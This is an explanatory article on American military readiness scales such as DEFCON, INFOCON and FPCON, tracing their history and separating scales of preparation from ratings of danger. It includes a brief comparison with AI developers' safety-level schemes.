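# DEFCON and Military Readiness Conditions as Scales of Preparation

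## What a readiness condition is, and how it differs from a danger rating

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is a five-step scale on which the United States military sets how ready its forces must be to fight. DEFCON 5 is the normal state and DEFCON 1 is maximum readiness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the country's most senior military officers, introduced the scale in 1959 for the combatant commands, which each run forces from several services in one region or for one function. A later, related scale, the force protection condition (FPCON), sets security measures against terrorism.

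DEFCON is a posture scale, which grades preparations, and each of its levels means that certain things must be in place. News reports and films usually present the DEFCON number as a gauge of how near the world is to nuclear war, which treats it as a hazard rating, a scale that grades a danger by how likely or how severe it is. A forecaster who puts a hurricane in category 4 is describing the wind, whereas a harbour master who orders every ship to double its moorings is requiring a preparation, which the crews can make even if they disagree about the weather.

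Readiness and danger tend to rise together because people prepare when they are worried, so a change of DEFCON is some evidence, though weak, of what commanders fear. A government may also raise readiness to impress an opponent, or as a precaution when it knows very little, and it may keep readiness low during a dangerous week to avoid provoking anyone. An outsider therefore cannot work out the chance of war from the DEFCON level alone.

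Official definitions are fairly consistent in describing readiness conditions by the preparation they require. Ralston (1999), in *Information Operations Condition*, a memorandum from the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defined DEFCON as a system of conditions "describing the types of actions required" to bring a command to the readiness that its situation calls for. The same paragraph lists the watch condition (WATCHCON) as a separate system, defined by how concerned intelligence staff are about a particular problem, which is much closer to a danger rating.

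Popular accounts confuse readiness with danger even when they quote the definitions. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), an explainer on an aviation news site, quotes the Joint Chiefs' 1959 memorandum level by level. All five definitions describe a "readiness posture", and none gives a likelihood of attack, yet the article introduces DEFCON as a ranking of perceived nuclear threat. Some later wording encourages this confusion. The DEFCON 1 entry in *Encyclopedia of WW3*, an amateur compilation that draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* and on an Army emergency plan, combines maximum readiness with signs that hostilities are imminent. This wording describes both the level and the circumstances that would justify it.

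### Trigger, level and measures

A single number can hide three separate things: the trigger that prompts someone to change the level, the level itself, which is only a label, and the measures people then take. Most confusion about readiness scales comes from hearing the label and guessing at the trigger and the measures.

Ralston's memorandum set up a new scale, the information operations condition (INFOCON), to protect the Defense Department's computer networks. Its table lists each condition's label, the criteria for declaring it and the resulting actions in separate columns. The criteria for INFOCON Bravo include intelligence that an adversary is targeting a specific system, and an attempted break-in that has not affected operations. The actions include immediately reviewing the security of all critical systems and disconnecting unclassified dial-up lines that nobody needs.

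The scale left room for judgment both in setting a level and in choosing measures. Ralston called the criteria broad guidance, not "concrete thresholds", and left the final judgment to the commander. An intruder who gets into a system and does no damage might warrant only Normal or Alpha in peacetime, but Charlie, two steps above Alpha, during a crisis. The responses listed for each level were recommendations unless the Secretary of Defense ordered them, and Ralston warned that overaggressive countermeasures could degrade the department's own systems and so help the attacker.

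INFOCON is also a posture scale that uses the vocabulary of a hazard rating. Ralston wrote that each level reflects a defensive posture, but the labels are "increased risk of attack", "specific risk of attack", "limited attack" and "general attack". Commanders had to keep their units at least as high as the level set from above, so a unit could be at Charlie ("limited attack") without having seen an intruder. Someone who heard only that a unit had gone to Charlie would reasonably conclude that it had been attacked, and would often be right.

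The measures required under a readiness condition can change while its name stays the same. From November 1958, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, required every base to keep two interceptors on five-minute alert under the condition called Normal Readiness. Regional commanders soon complained that this left too few crews and aircraft for training. In July 1959, according to one of NORAD's half-yearly histories, headquarters relaxed the rule for bases that did not have to police an air defence identification zone, a belt of airspace in which aircraft must identify themselves. Those bases now had to keep the two aircraft on five-minute alert only outside duty hours. The condition was still called Normal Readiness, although many airfields had fewer fighters ready to go.

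Ten years later the White House deliberately used the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), a memorandum to President Nixon, describes actions that the Soviet Union would be able to notice but that would not threaten it. The orders raised the readiness of selected forces without changing the DEFCON. The DEFCON is therefore an incomplete record even of posture, which it is supposed to track.

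### Where DEFCON came from

American forces went on alert long before they had a common scale of readiness. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), an introduction to a collection of declassified records, traces alerts from the Berlin crisis of 1948 through the Suez and Taiwan crises of the 1950s. Each command had its own readiness conditions, with its own names and rules.

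NORAD's readiness conditions were among the more elaborate. Its regulation of November 1958 had three broad conditions, Normal, Increased and Maximum Readiness. It also had three warnings about the enemy, which NORAD described in its history for the second half of 1958. Air Defense Warning White meant that commanders did not consider an attack by aircraft or missiles probable or imminent, Yellow meant that an attack was probable, and Red meant that it was imminent or under way. The regulation therefore contained both a readiness scale and a danger scale a year before DEFCON existed.

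The same regulation shows why a posture scale is useful. The older American rules had specified alert duties only for normal conditions. When NORAD wanted more aircraft on alert during the Middle East crisis of 1958, its staff had to send messages to each commander specifying the increase by number and location. The new regulation attached a standard set of duties to every condition, so that declaring the condition was enough. A posture scale lets people debate and write down the response in advance, then start it with one short message in an emergency. The drawback is that the message triggers every duty in the set, including any that suit the moment badly.

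Standardising duties within one command did not reduce the confusion between commands. The Joint Chiefs had been considering a uniform system since 1958. According to NORAD's account of late 1959, officials recognised that the variety of directives could have caused "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs approved the new system on 25 August 1959 and it took effect on 1 November, which is why reference works give both dates. The purpose of their memorandum was to give the commands clear and timely direction and to let people at the top work out quickly how ready each command was. The number was therefore meant for use both in orders to the commands and in reports from them.

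NORAD's near-contemporary history describes the five defense conditions as the Joint Chiefs' own system for American commands, separate from the agreement with Canada. That agreement, which took effect on 2 October 1959, covered how the two governments would consult before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of tension. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* instead says that communication mix-ups during an air defence exercise called Top Hand led the United States and Canada to agree on the five conditions. The mix-ups may well have contributed to the system's adoption. As a binational command, NORAD was not bound by the new scale. It kept its own regulation for the time being, translated its conditions into DEFCONs when talking to the Joint Chiefs, and in January 1960 asked Canada's chiefs of staff to approve a version that used the common system.

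The last column below shows the translation. It was a rough fit because NORAD's Normal Readiness covered two DEFCONs and its Increased Readiness covered another two.

| Level | Exercise name | Readiness, as the Joint Chiefs defined it in 1959 | NORAD's own condition in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal; forces can sustain it indefinitely | Normal Readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Closer intelligence watch and analysis of the area of tension | Normal Readiness, with increased intelligence watch |
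| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain forces above normal readiness | Increased Readiness, conditions 1 and 2 |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum | Increased Readiness, conditions 3 and 4 |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum; highest preparedness to carry out war plans | Maximum Readiness (Air Defense Readiness) |

A lower DEFCON number means higher readiness, so "raising" the DEFCON means moving to a smaller number. The Joint Chiefs described DEFCON 5 as the best balance between readiness and the routine training and equipping of forces. They wanted forces to be at that level most of the time because standing alert takes time away from training, the same trade-off that NORAD's regional commanders had complained about. The levels apply command by command, so one command can be at DEFCON 3 while another stays at 5, and there need not be a single national figure.

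The exercise names are meant to prevent people from mistaking a drill for a real order. Commands regularly rehearse these changes over the same communication networks that would carry the real order, and somebody who had missed the start of an exercise might believe a practice message reading "DEFCON 1". A crew that receives "Cocked Pistol" knows it is a drill. The separate names are also meant to stop crews from dismissing a real DEFCON order as practice. The air defence warnings had exercise names too, Snowman for White, Lemon Juice for Yellow and Apple Jack for Red.

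Above DEFCON 1, the 1959 scheme had a Defense Emergency (exercise name Hot Box), and NORAD had an Air Defense Emergency (Big Noise). Later documents class both as emergency conditions (EMERGCONs) and group them with the five DEFCONs as alert conditions (LERTCONs). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) listed all three abbreviations in the glossary to their emergency procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* gives definitions of the two emergencies that differ in kind from those in the table. A Defense Emergency means that a senior commander has confirmed a major attack on American forces overseas or on allied forces, or an open attack of any kind on the United States. An Air Defense Emergency means that an air or missile attack on the continental United States, Canada or American installations in Greenland is probable, imminent or under way.

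Declarations of emergency are statements about what an enemy is doing. The Federation of American Scientists adds that, by definition, other forces go to DEFCON 1 during an emergency condition. This is the one point where the system has a fixed rule linking a finding about the world to a level of readiness. A declaration also had a political consequence. In December 1959 the Department of Defense (1959) told the White House that either emergency would bring the President into a telephone conference with the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs, as President Eisenhower had wished.

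### Related scales

The abbreviation has spawned many others. The main American ones differ chiefly in who or what has to be ready.

| Scale | Levels, from normal to highest | What it prepares |
|---|---|---|
| FPCON (force protection condition) | Normal, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta | Security of military sites and people against terrorism |
| REDCON (readiness condition) | 4 to 1 | A single Army unit, which must be ready to move within an hour at REDCON-4 and within 15 minutes at REDCON-2 |
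| WATCHCON (watch condition) | 4 to 1 | Intelligence watch and reconnaissance, notably by American and South Korean forces observing North Korea |
| INFOCON, later CYBERCON (information and cyber operations conditions) | Normal, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta in the 1999 version | Defence of military computer networks |
| COGCON (continuity of government condition) | 4 to 1 | Federal officials and alternate sites, so that government can carry on after a catastrophe |

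REDCON is the purest posture scale of these because its levels consist of conditions an inspector could check, such as stowed equipment, manned weapons and minutes to departure. WATCHCON is the least pure because it is both a danger rating and a posture scale. In Korea, its level determines how closely intelligence staff watch, but its steps correspond to signs of an important or a vital threat.

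The scales can influence one another, but they don't have to change together. Ralston noted that a change of DEFCON might prompt a change of INFOCON, or the reverse, and left local commanders to decide whether it should. He also told commands to protect news of any INFOCON change because an adversary could learn from it, though the labels were unclassified. An organisation that publishes its level reveals something about its defences, even if unintentionally.

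Some developers of advanced AI have built similar scales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the AI Safety Level (ASL) in 2023 as a name for graded sets of safeguards, meaning the security, access and deployment measures it applies to a model. The trigger is a capability threshold, a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The level is the ASL number, and the safeguards are the measures. The same ambiguity arises here, because people have also used "ASL" for the class of model that needs the safeguards, so a report that a model "is ASL-3" can be mistaken for a rating of how dangerous the model is. American commands had readiness scales before 1959 and have shared a common one since. They have used it in exercises and real alerts, and partly declassified records show what happened when the level changed.

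## What the written orders require at each DEFCON, and who may give them

The Joint Chiefs' 1959 memorandum that created DEFCON, SM-833-59, "Uniform Readiness Conditions", defines the five levels in terms general enough to fit an Army division in Germany or a submarine squadron in the Pacific. It leaves almost all the practical details, such as when to load bombers or recall soldiers from leave, to others. In the definitions quoted by The Aviationist, DEFCON 3 applies to "certain portions of the assigned forces" without naming them, and DEFCON 2 may require some deployments and "selected civil actions", in keeping with the command's mission.

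Lower-level orders contain the practical detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in their 1979 emergency procedures that the armed services and combatant commands often based their own procedures on the Chiefs' and copied extracts from them. A command's staff planned for its forces, and a wing's staff wrote checklists for its crews, all using the same DEFCON numbers. The requirements at a given DEFCON therefore depend on the command, the unit and the year.

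### Words about preparation and words about the situation

The 1959 definitions mention circumstances only once, at DEFCON 4, where staff must keep analysing the political and military situation "in the area of tension". The phrase implies that there is already tension somewhere.

Later definitions put more weight on the situation. The Federation of American Scientists, using wording that follows older editions of the Defense Department's dictionary, calls the DEFCONs "progressive alert postures" that are "graduated to match situations of varying military severity". Ralston's 1999 definition ends with the readiness "required by the situation".

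"Graduated to match" could describe either a posture scale or a hazard rating, but the rest of the definition fits a posture scale better. The levels are meant mainly for messages between the Joint Chiefs and the commanders, who learn about the danger from intelligence reports and need the DEFCON to know how to respond.

Some popular guides nevertheless treat the levels as descriptions of the danger. *DEFCON Levels*, a guide on Veteran.com, pairs each readiness level with a situation. It matches DEFCON 3 with regional tensions that might involve American forces, and DEFCON 2 with possible hostile action and a serious threat to American forces or allies. Its descriptions of readiness stay close to the Chiefs' 1959 wording, but most of the situations have no counterpart in it.

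According to the *Encyclopedia of WW3*, DEFCON 4 and DEFCON 3 also forbid commands to take measures that others could consider provocative or that could disclose operational plans. The encyclopedia lists a Joint Chiefs' document on the alert system, dated 29 January 1981, among the sources for its table, but does not match individual lines to documents, so its entry is weaker evidence of the ban than an original order would be. The ban is consistent with a scale of preparation, since a commander at DEFCON 3 can tighten security and review plans without giving an opponent a reason to respond in kind. The entry for DEFCON 2 omits the ban and lists preliminary steps that would let forces reach maximum readiness with little delay.

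### The 1964 checklist of a SAC wing

The most detailed public description of the levels at a single base comes from a checklist that the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing used in September 1964 at Forbes Air Force Base in Kansas. The wing belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. It had two squadrons of RB-47s, jets that intercepted enemy radar and other electronic signals, and one squadron of Atlas intercontinental missiles. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* describes the checklist as the first full declassification of what SAC did at the various levels. The checklist's summaries cover SAC's bombers, tankers and missiles as well as the wing's own aircraft.

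**DEFCON 4** was SAC's ordinary state for many years, one step above what the Joint Chiefs called normal. It meant more intelligence work, tighter security and some preparation for moving to a higher state of readiness. Even at this level, by 1960 SAC aimed to have 30 per cent of its aircraft able to take off within half an hour of notice. It later raised the share to half, and it cut the time to 15 minutes once the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles.

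At **DEFCON 3**, the battle staff, the officers who run a base in an emergency, assembles and prepares plans to disperse aircraft to other airfields. Guards tighten security. Aircraft may fly no more than four hours from base. Maintenance crews work around the clock to put idle missiles on alert. SAC also launches its airborne command post and radio relay aircraft, which could pass on orders if an attack destroyed its ground headquarters.

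**DEFCON 2.** The checklist requires "immediate generation of the SAC force", which means bringing aircraft, missiles and crews from their normal state to readiness for launch. Everyone on leave returns, and crews assigned to the first wave must stay on base. Nearly all flying stops so that mechanics can prepare the bombers, with exceptions for airborne alert, command post and test aircraft. Officers give each crew a combat mission folder containing its route and targets, which the crew reviews. Missile sites cut all nonessential communications and admit only the launch crews.

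At DEFCON 2, SAC also took temporary control of missiles from Air Force Systems Command, which tested new weapons at Vandenberg in California and Cape Canaveral in Florida. An agreement between the two commands covered any missile there that technicians could fit with a nuclear warhead and launch. DEFCON 2 therefore interrupted missile development as well as crew training.

At **DEFCON 1**, bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft, start the engines and receive a coded message that the DEFCON has changed. They shut the engines down and stay on board. Their commanders must be able to keep aircraft and crews in this "cocked" configuration indefinitely, within the limits of the order. Missile crews sit at their launch consoles and bring the launch generators on line. SAC had its own further step, DEFCON 1M, at which missile crews ran the countdown to the last point where they could hold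 it.

The items on this list build on one another. Crews who have studied their folders at DEFCON 2 need only walk to their aircraft at DEFCON 1. The lower levels of readiness mainly shorten the time needed to reach the next level.

The wing's own aircraft had a different job from the bombers and followed a separate timetable. At "A hour", when forces began to generate, eleven RB-47s would move to Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. At "E hour", when the country carried out its nuclear war plan, they would take off from wherever they were. Three would cover the Far East and eight Europe, listening for hostile forces, while the missile squadron fired its nine Atlases.

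The checklist is good evidence of what SAC ordered, but it doesn't show whether anyone carried out the orders. Logs and unit histories would be needed to establish whether the idle missiles came onto alert on time or how many people returned from leave. The checklist also covers only one command in one year. The Aviationist says leave is canceled at DEFCON 3, a step earlier than in the SAC checklist, and both may be right for different commands or decades.

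### Recall orders at a modern base

The Defense Department keeps its current DEFCON procedures secret, but some public unit-level instructions show how a change would reach the people who must act on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Recall Operations* (2018) is an instruction for the 552nd Air Control Wing, which flies radar surveillance aircraft from Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. It lists a raised DEFCON among the reasons commanders may recall staff to duty. The others are a national or local emergency, carrying out a plan from the wing or a higher headquarters, an inspection, and a local exercise.

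The word "may" leaves the wing's commander a good deal of choice. A general recall brings everybody in, while a selective recall brings in only the people needed for a particular mission and the rest of the base works normally. Under a telephone standby, staff must stay at home and be able to answer within six rings. The mildest version only tests whether the calls get through, and people report at the start of their next normal shift.

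In a general recall, each person on a roster contacts the next few. A voicemail does not count, and a text message counts only if the recipient acknowledges it. People must report without stopping to shower or eat, but they must obey the speed limit. Those ordered to bring their mobility bags leave them in the car while they sign in. Unit coordinators must check the rosters at least once a month to keep the telephone numbers correct.

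During a recall, callers pass on reporting instructions and nothing about the mission, so an airman on the way to the base may not know the reason for it. A neighbour who sees cars queueing at the gate before dawn can't tell whether the cause is a raised DEFCON or an inspection.

### Who may change the level

Under the Joint Chiefs' 1979 procedures, the general chain of command ran from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then, through the Joint Chiefs, to the heads of the combatant commands. The President and the Secretary, or their deputies or successors, together made up the "National Command Authorities". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs passed on urgent orders as the Chiefs' representative. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 took the Joint Chiefs out of the chain of command, though a president may still send orders through the Chairman.

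The exact rule on who may set the DEFCON is not public. The Joint Chiefs' 1984 edition has a paragraph headed "Authority to Declare" in its section on the alert system, but censors removed the text below the heading. The Aviationist says that the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders determine the level. That agrees with the chain of command and with what officials have done, but it doesn't specify which of them can act without asking the others, or in what circumstances.

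Papers from the end of 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, show how readiness was ordinarily lowered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) reported to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, on 28 November that the commands were authorized to return to DEFCON 5 "except where specific situations dictate otherwise". Taylor (1962), writing as Chairman in *Memorandum from General Taylor to McNamara, December 26*, said that the reduced readiness of the forces committed to Cuba had taken effect on 28 November with McNamara's approval, and that the Chiefs now wanted to lower it further, to approximately normal. The military recommended these reductions and the civilian secretary decided on them, but an order to raise readiness might not leave time for an exchange of memoranda.

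The same papers show how little a phrase like "approximately normal" conveys. Legere (1962), in *Memorandum from L.J. Legere to McGeorge Bundy, December 28*, told the President's national security adviser that two of the Chiefs' paragraphs were not very clear. Legere had telephoned or visited the officer who drafted them to ask what they meant. High-level reconnaissance flights would continue at about two a day. For low-level flights, four aircraft would be ready at 12 hours' notice and eight at 24 hours' notice. McNamara was really approving those numbers, but a White House staff member could not get them from the written recommendation.

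Combatant commanders have had some power to raise readiness themselves. Under the 1964 checklist, either the Joint Chiefs or SAC's commander, depending on the circumstances, could set A hour, which started force generation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commander of NORAD declares an Air Defense Emergency. That declaration sends other forces to DEFCON 1, so one officer's finding about an incoming attack could raise the readiness of many other commands. The Department of Defense had arranged for a telephone conference with the President to follow the declaration.

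Because authority is split this way, commands can readily stand at different levels. A commander facing a local threat can prepare for it without taking bomber crews on another continent away from training. In November 1962, the Chiefs' exception for "specific situations" let most commands return to normal while some stayed at a higher level. Levels can also differ within a single command. In 1973 the Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, came off DEFCON 3 more than two weeks after the rest of European Command.

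### Consulting Canada

Authority was hardest to settle at NORAD because it answered to both the American and Canadian governments. The United States could not set the readiness of Canadian forces by its own order alone.

Canada had reason to want a say, because a rise in American readiness could draw it into a confrontation its government had not chosen. The National Security Archive cites State Department memoranda from 1959 reporting that Canadian officials were growing anxious about SAC aircraft flying over Canada with nuclear weapons. They feared the flights might trigger a war between East and West.

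The consultation agreement of October 1959 applied when, in NORAD's summary, "factors of overriding political significance" were involved. The Joint Chiefs and Canada's Chiefs of Staff Committee would each consult their own political leaders and try to agree on whether to raise NORAD's readiness. The two governments would hold parallel talks and, if they agreed, authorize NORAD's commander to order the increase. Meanwhile, both sides would keep the commander supplied with the best available information about the world situation so that NORAD could anticipate a change in either direction.

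As part of the decision to increase readiness, the two countries also had to agree on whether to announce it and in what terms. Officials clearly expected people to read meaning into a change of readiness. The countries also promised to warn each other of important training exercises where possible, so that neither government would be unprepared for questions from the public.

The agreement secured political consent but added delay. That trade-off is reasonable during a slow crisis but poor when radar operators can see bombers approaching. Censors have removed a passage immediately before NORAD's summary of these terms and another after it, so it is unclear from the public text how far the commander could act alone in a sudden attack.

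### Readiness and permission to use nuclear weapons

No DEFCON, including DEFCON 1, gives anyone permission to use a nuclear weapon. The Joint Chiefs' 1984 procedures define "release" as the President's authorization, given to a commander through the Joint Chiefs, to use nuclear weapons. The definition does not mention the Secretary of Defense, who shares in the general authority over the forces. The procedures also cover alert messages and nuclear execution messages in separate chapters.

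The wording on who could order the nuclear war plan carried out became stricter over time. In 1979 the orders were to come from the National Command Authorities, which included the Secretary of Defense. By 1984 the corresponding sentence said they were to come from the President.

SAC built the same separation into its messages. In 1964 it sorted them into two groups, Blue Dot and Red Dot. Blue Dot messages covered preparation, including any change of DEFCON. Red Dot messages launched the force and sent it to its targets. For a bomber crew there were normally three separate orders:

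1. A Blue Dot message puts the crew at DEFCON 1, in the aircraft with the engines off.
2. A Red Dot message tells the crew to take off and fly to a checkpoint, where the bomber circles. SAC called this positive control.
3. A further message, Red Dot 4, tells the crew to go on and attack.

If the third order never came, the bomber could not go past the checkpoint. Missiles cannot wait after launch, so Red Dot 4 was the order to fire them. SAC could apparently also have used Red Dot 4 on its own after a surprise attack, and the bombers would then have flown straight to their targets.

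A positive control launch automatically put SAC at DEFCON 1, since crews already in the air were at maximum readiness, but going to DEFCON 1 did not trigger a launch.

One complication is pre-delegation, the practice of giving commanders authority in advance in case an attack cuts them off from the President. One of SAC's Blue Dot messages was for a change involving its commander under such arrangements. Pre-delegation weakens the rule that only the President can release the weapons, although the authority still came from a president, not from the DEFCON.

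Readiness conditions have also affected where nuclear weapons could go, even without permission to fire them. Until mid-1959, under an agreement with Canada, American interceptors with nuclear rockets could cross the border only during Air Defense Warning Yellow or Red, and only as far as 54 degrees north. A new agreement dropped the geographical limit and replaced the warnings, which were findings about the enemy, with a readiness condition. The interceptors could enter Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared Air Defense Readiness, the equivalent of DEFCON 1, or anything higher. In December 1959 the Joint Chiefs similarly allowed nuclear-armed interceptors in Alaska to fly under Increased Readiness, which NORAD equated with DEFCON 3 and 2. NORAD had asked for the change in March, arguing that Alaska's closeness to the Soviet Union left little time to react.

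A posture scale thus replaced a danger rating for this purpose. The change made the posture level more consequential, because declaring it now opened a border to nuclear weapons as well as setting duties for crews. The two governments' agreement took effect on 30 June 1959, but NORAD did not learn of it until August and told its subordinate commands on 16 October. It added the new terms to its own regulation on 1 December.

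## Force protection conditions and the separate rating of terrorist threat

The American armed forces rate the danger of terrorism on one scale and set their own security posture on another. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gives each country a terrorism threat level, and commanders set a force protection condition (FPCON) for their bases, ships and offices. A commander has to weigh the threat when choosing an FPCON, but no table converts threat levels into FPCONs.

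### The five conditions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Antiterrorism (AT) Standards* (2006) contains the most detailed public list of measures. The department has since moved the list to a newer instruction with restricted circulation. Later official definitions are similar, although the Marianas Business Journal, a newspaper on Guam, quoted one for Bravo that covers any "hostile act" as well as terrorism.

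| Condition | When it applies | Some of the measures | How long a base can sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A general global threat | Control access; spot-check some vehicles and people; lock and inspect unused rooms | Routine |
| Alpha | A greater general threat of unpredictable kind and extent | More spot checks; brief staff and families on suspicious activity; test the mass warning system; review plans for barriers | Indefinitely |
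| Bravo | A greater or more predictable threat | Move cars and bins away from important buildings; check visitors' identity and some of their bags; screen mail | A long period may affect operations and relations with local authorities |
| Charlie | An incident, or intelligence that an attack or targeting is likely | Call in more staff; limit the entry points; put out barriers against vehicles; fly only essential missions | A long period may cause hardship |
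| Delta | An attack in the immediate area, or intelligence that one on a specific place or person is imminent | Identify everyone; search every vehicle and bag; close the base's schools; restrict non-essential movement | Not for extended periods |

Each condition includes the measures of those below it, so most changes make an existing routine stricter. At Normal, guards spot-check incoming vehicles, and at Alpha they check more of them. At Bravo, they also randomly search vehicles entering critical areas, looking hardest at vans large enough to hide a big bomb. At Charlie, traffic comes in through fewer entrances. At Delta, guards search every vehicle, except possibly pre-screened, constantly secured cars carrying important visitors under escort.

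Under Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, staff must also review the measures for higher conditions, which makes it faster to move up to the next one. Bases must rehearse all the measures from their usual condition up to Charlie at least once a year, and practise Delta on part of the site.

As with DEFCON, the requirements at a given level vary from place to place. A Navy warship at Alpha in a port that the Navy doesn't control should, if possible, keep vehicles 100 feet away in the United States and 400 feet away abroad.

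FPCON levels, like INFOCON levels, are defined partly by circumstances, so a move to Charlie is some evidence of danger. A move to Bravo is weaker evidence, since a commander can order it because of a general worry. Even so, the Department of Defense described the system as a commander's main way "to apply an operational decision" about protection. The department calls the measures "recommended" in its definition, but its procedures require staff to carry them out at once unless someone with the authority waives them in writing.

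### How analysts rate the threat

The director of the DIA sets the threat level for each country, including the United States. Under the 2006 standards, the level applies whether or not American personnel are there, so a country with no American base to guard can have a high threat level and no FPCON. The Department of Defense's *DoD Antiterrorism Program Support to Force Protection* (2025), the current policy, leaves this task to the DIA, which draws on all sources of intelligence and on input from the combatant commands and the armed services.

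The four terrorist threat levels are Low, Moderate, Significant and High. Roughly, High means an active group hostile to Americans prefers attacks that kill many people, and Low means analysts have found no group that poses a threat. The older joint manual on antiterrorism described the levels this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Combating Terrorism* later replaced that manual and combined its subject with counterterrorism, the offensive side of the work.

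Threat assessments under the 2006 standards cover a terrorist group's capabilities, intentions, and recent activity, and whether local conditions make attacks easier. They do not cover a base's own defenses, such as the height of its fence or the number of its guards.

A regional combatant commander may also set a threat level for a particular unit, base or area, using the DIA's definitions. This is useful when a city is more dangerous than the country as a whole. Two bases in one country may therefore have different official threat levels, which matters when comparing their force protection conditions.

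Threat levels directly trigger a few duties. At Significant or above, staff must assess the vulnerability of the off-base housing, schools, daycare centres and transport routes that military families use. Most of these duties are studies and plans, while the FPCON determines which security measures the guards at the gate carry out.

### From a threat level to a condition

The Department of Defense's 2006 standards divide the commander's problem into three assessments. The threat assessment covers who might attack and how. The criticality assessment covers what the base would lose, including how important each asset is, whether something else could do its job, and how quickly staff could repair or replace it. The vulnerability assessment covers how easily an attacker could get at those assets, and any site with 300 or more personnel needs one at least once a year. The commander must then balance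 the remaining risk against the mission, using the guards and money available.

The standards contain no formula for combining these. Suppose analysts rate a country Significant and the regional commander sets Alpha as the minimum condition for every base there.

One base has the region's only refuelling aircraft. Its fence runs along a public road, its main gate opens onto a town street, and 4,000 people work inside. A van bomb could get close to the hangars and stop refuelling across the region for months. Bravo addresses much of this risk by moving parked cars back from the buildings and requiring guards to look closely at delivery vans. The base has enough guards to sustain these measures, so its commander sets Bravo.

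The other base, a supply depot in open country, has 150 staff. Two other depots hold the same stocks. Lorries approach along a mile of private road, and guards can stop them long before they reach a building. The depot has twelve guards, who would have to work extra shifts under Bravo for little additional protection. Its commander stays at Alpha and adds random lorry searches.

Both commanders accept the same threat rating. If the first base moved its main gate and built a blast wall, it might return to FPCON Alpha while the threat rating stayed at Significant.

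The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over base where Rubio, Hegseth live raise security concerns* (2026) reported that two American bases, MacDill in Florida and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, went to Charlie in March 2026, when bases generally were at Bravo during the war with Iran. MacDill is the headquarters of Central Command, which was running the American operations against Iran, so its importance alone could have justified more protection. But a suspicious package closed its visitor centre that Monday, and a security incident on Wednesday kept people sheltering indoors for hours. An Air Force spokesperson said that commanders adjust security "in accordance with local threat assessments", so the two bases may have gone to Charlie because they faced more danger than the others.

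### Who may raise a condition, and who may lower it

The rule on who may set the FPCON is public, unlike the exact rule for the DEFCON. The regional combatant commander sets a baseline for the whole area. Subordinate commanders choose a condition for the people and property they are responsible for. They may go above the baseline on their own authority but need the higher commander's written agreement to go below it. In the continental United States, Northern Command sets the baseline.

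The rule favours caution. A colonel who sees something worrying at the gate can tighten security immediately, but has to persuade a superior in writing to relax the baseline.

A commander can also add measures without changing the condition. The 2006 standards recommend considering a lower condition with extra local and random measures instead of the full list for the next one. Random measures make a base harder for an attacker to study. For example, guards might search every bag one morning and patrol the fence the next. Some bases mark the additions with a plus sign, as in "Alpha+", according to *Force Protection Condition Levels (FPCON)*, a guide on Military.com. Before one nationwide increase to Bravo, the Pentagon was at Alpha with selected Bravo measures, a spokesman said in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Security levels boosted at DOD facilities nationwide*. The increase probably changed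 less there than at a base that had taken only the Alpha measures.

The Department of Defense's 2025 policy also covers conflicts between an FPCON and a DEFCON. A raised DEFCON may require aircraft to fly and staff to report quickly, while a raised FPCON cuts flying and slows entry at the gate. In such cases, regional combatant commanders may modify the mandatory FPCON measures.

The same policy requires commanders to give notice of any change in condition that significantly affects the host country or the American public. They must inform the State Department and American embassies, or the Department of Homeland Security if the change is inside the United States. If threat information prompted the change, they must pass that on too, so that diplomats can decide for themselves whether the embassy should do the same. The notice is "not a request for concurrence", so an ambassador cannot veto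 the change.

### Why THREATCON became FPCON

Until June 2001 the military called its force protection conditions THREATCONs, short for terrorist threat conditions. People confused them with the State Department's ratings of terrorist danger. In the same city, an embassy could have a "threat" label for the level of danger while a base had one for the measures a commander had ordered.

The old rules made it easy to mistake the conditions for ratings of the terrorist threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *THREATCON System* reproduces a version in which the conditions "describe the progressive level of a terrorist threat", but the next sentence calls the same definitions "recommended security measures". The change of name to "force protection conditions" removed the word "threat" but did not change the individual classifications or measures.

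The change of name did not end the confusion between force protection conditions and threat levels. When American bases went to Bravo in 2026, RBC-Ukraine's headline, *After Iran strikes, US raises threat level at bases worldwide* (2026), called the condition a threat level. The article also called Bravo the second-highest condition, although Charlie and Delta are both higher.

Britain made a larger change in 2006. Its Ministry of Defence had used BIKINI alert states since 1970, running from White through Black, Black Special and Amber to Red. These states were defined by how likely an attack was and how much officials knew about its target, and they also determined the level of security at government buildings.

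The replacement had two scales. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a government intelligence body, rates the threat from international terrorism as Low, Moderate, Substantial, Severe or Critical. Government sites have a separate response level of Normal, Heightened or Exceptional. When the scheme began, Substantial and Severe roughly corresponded to Heightened, and only Critical to Exceptional, but a site could take account of its own vulnerability. This default saves time and makes a site's measures easier to explain. It also ties security more closely to the threat rating than the American rules do. The colour-coded public alert that the United States introduced in 2002 put danger and protective measures on a single scale.

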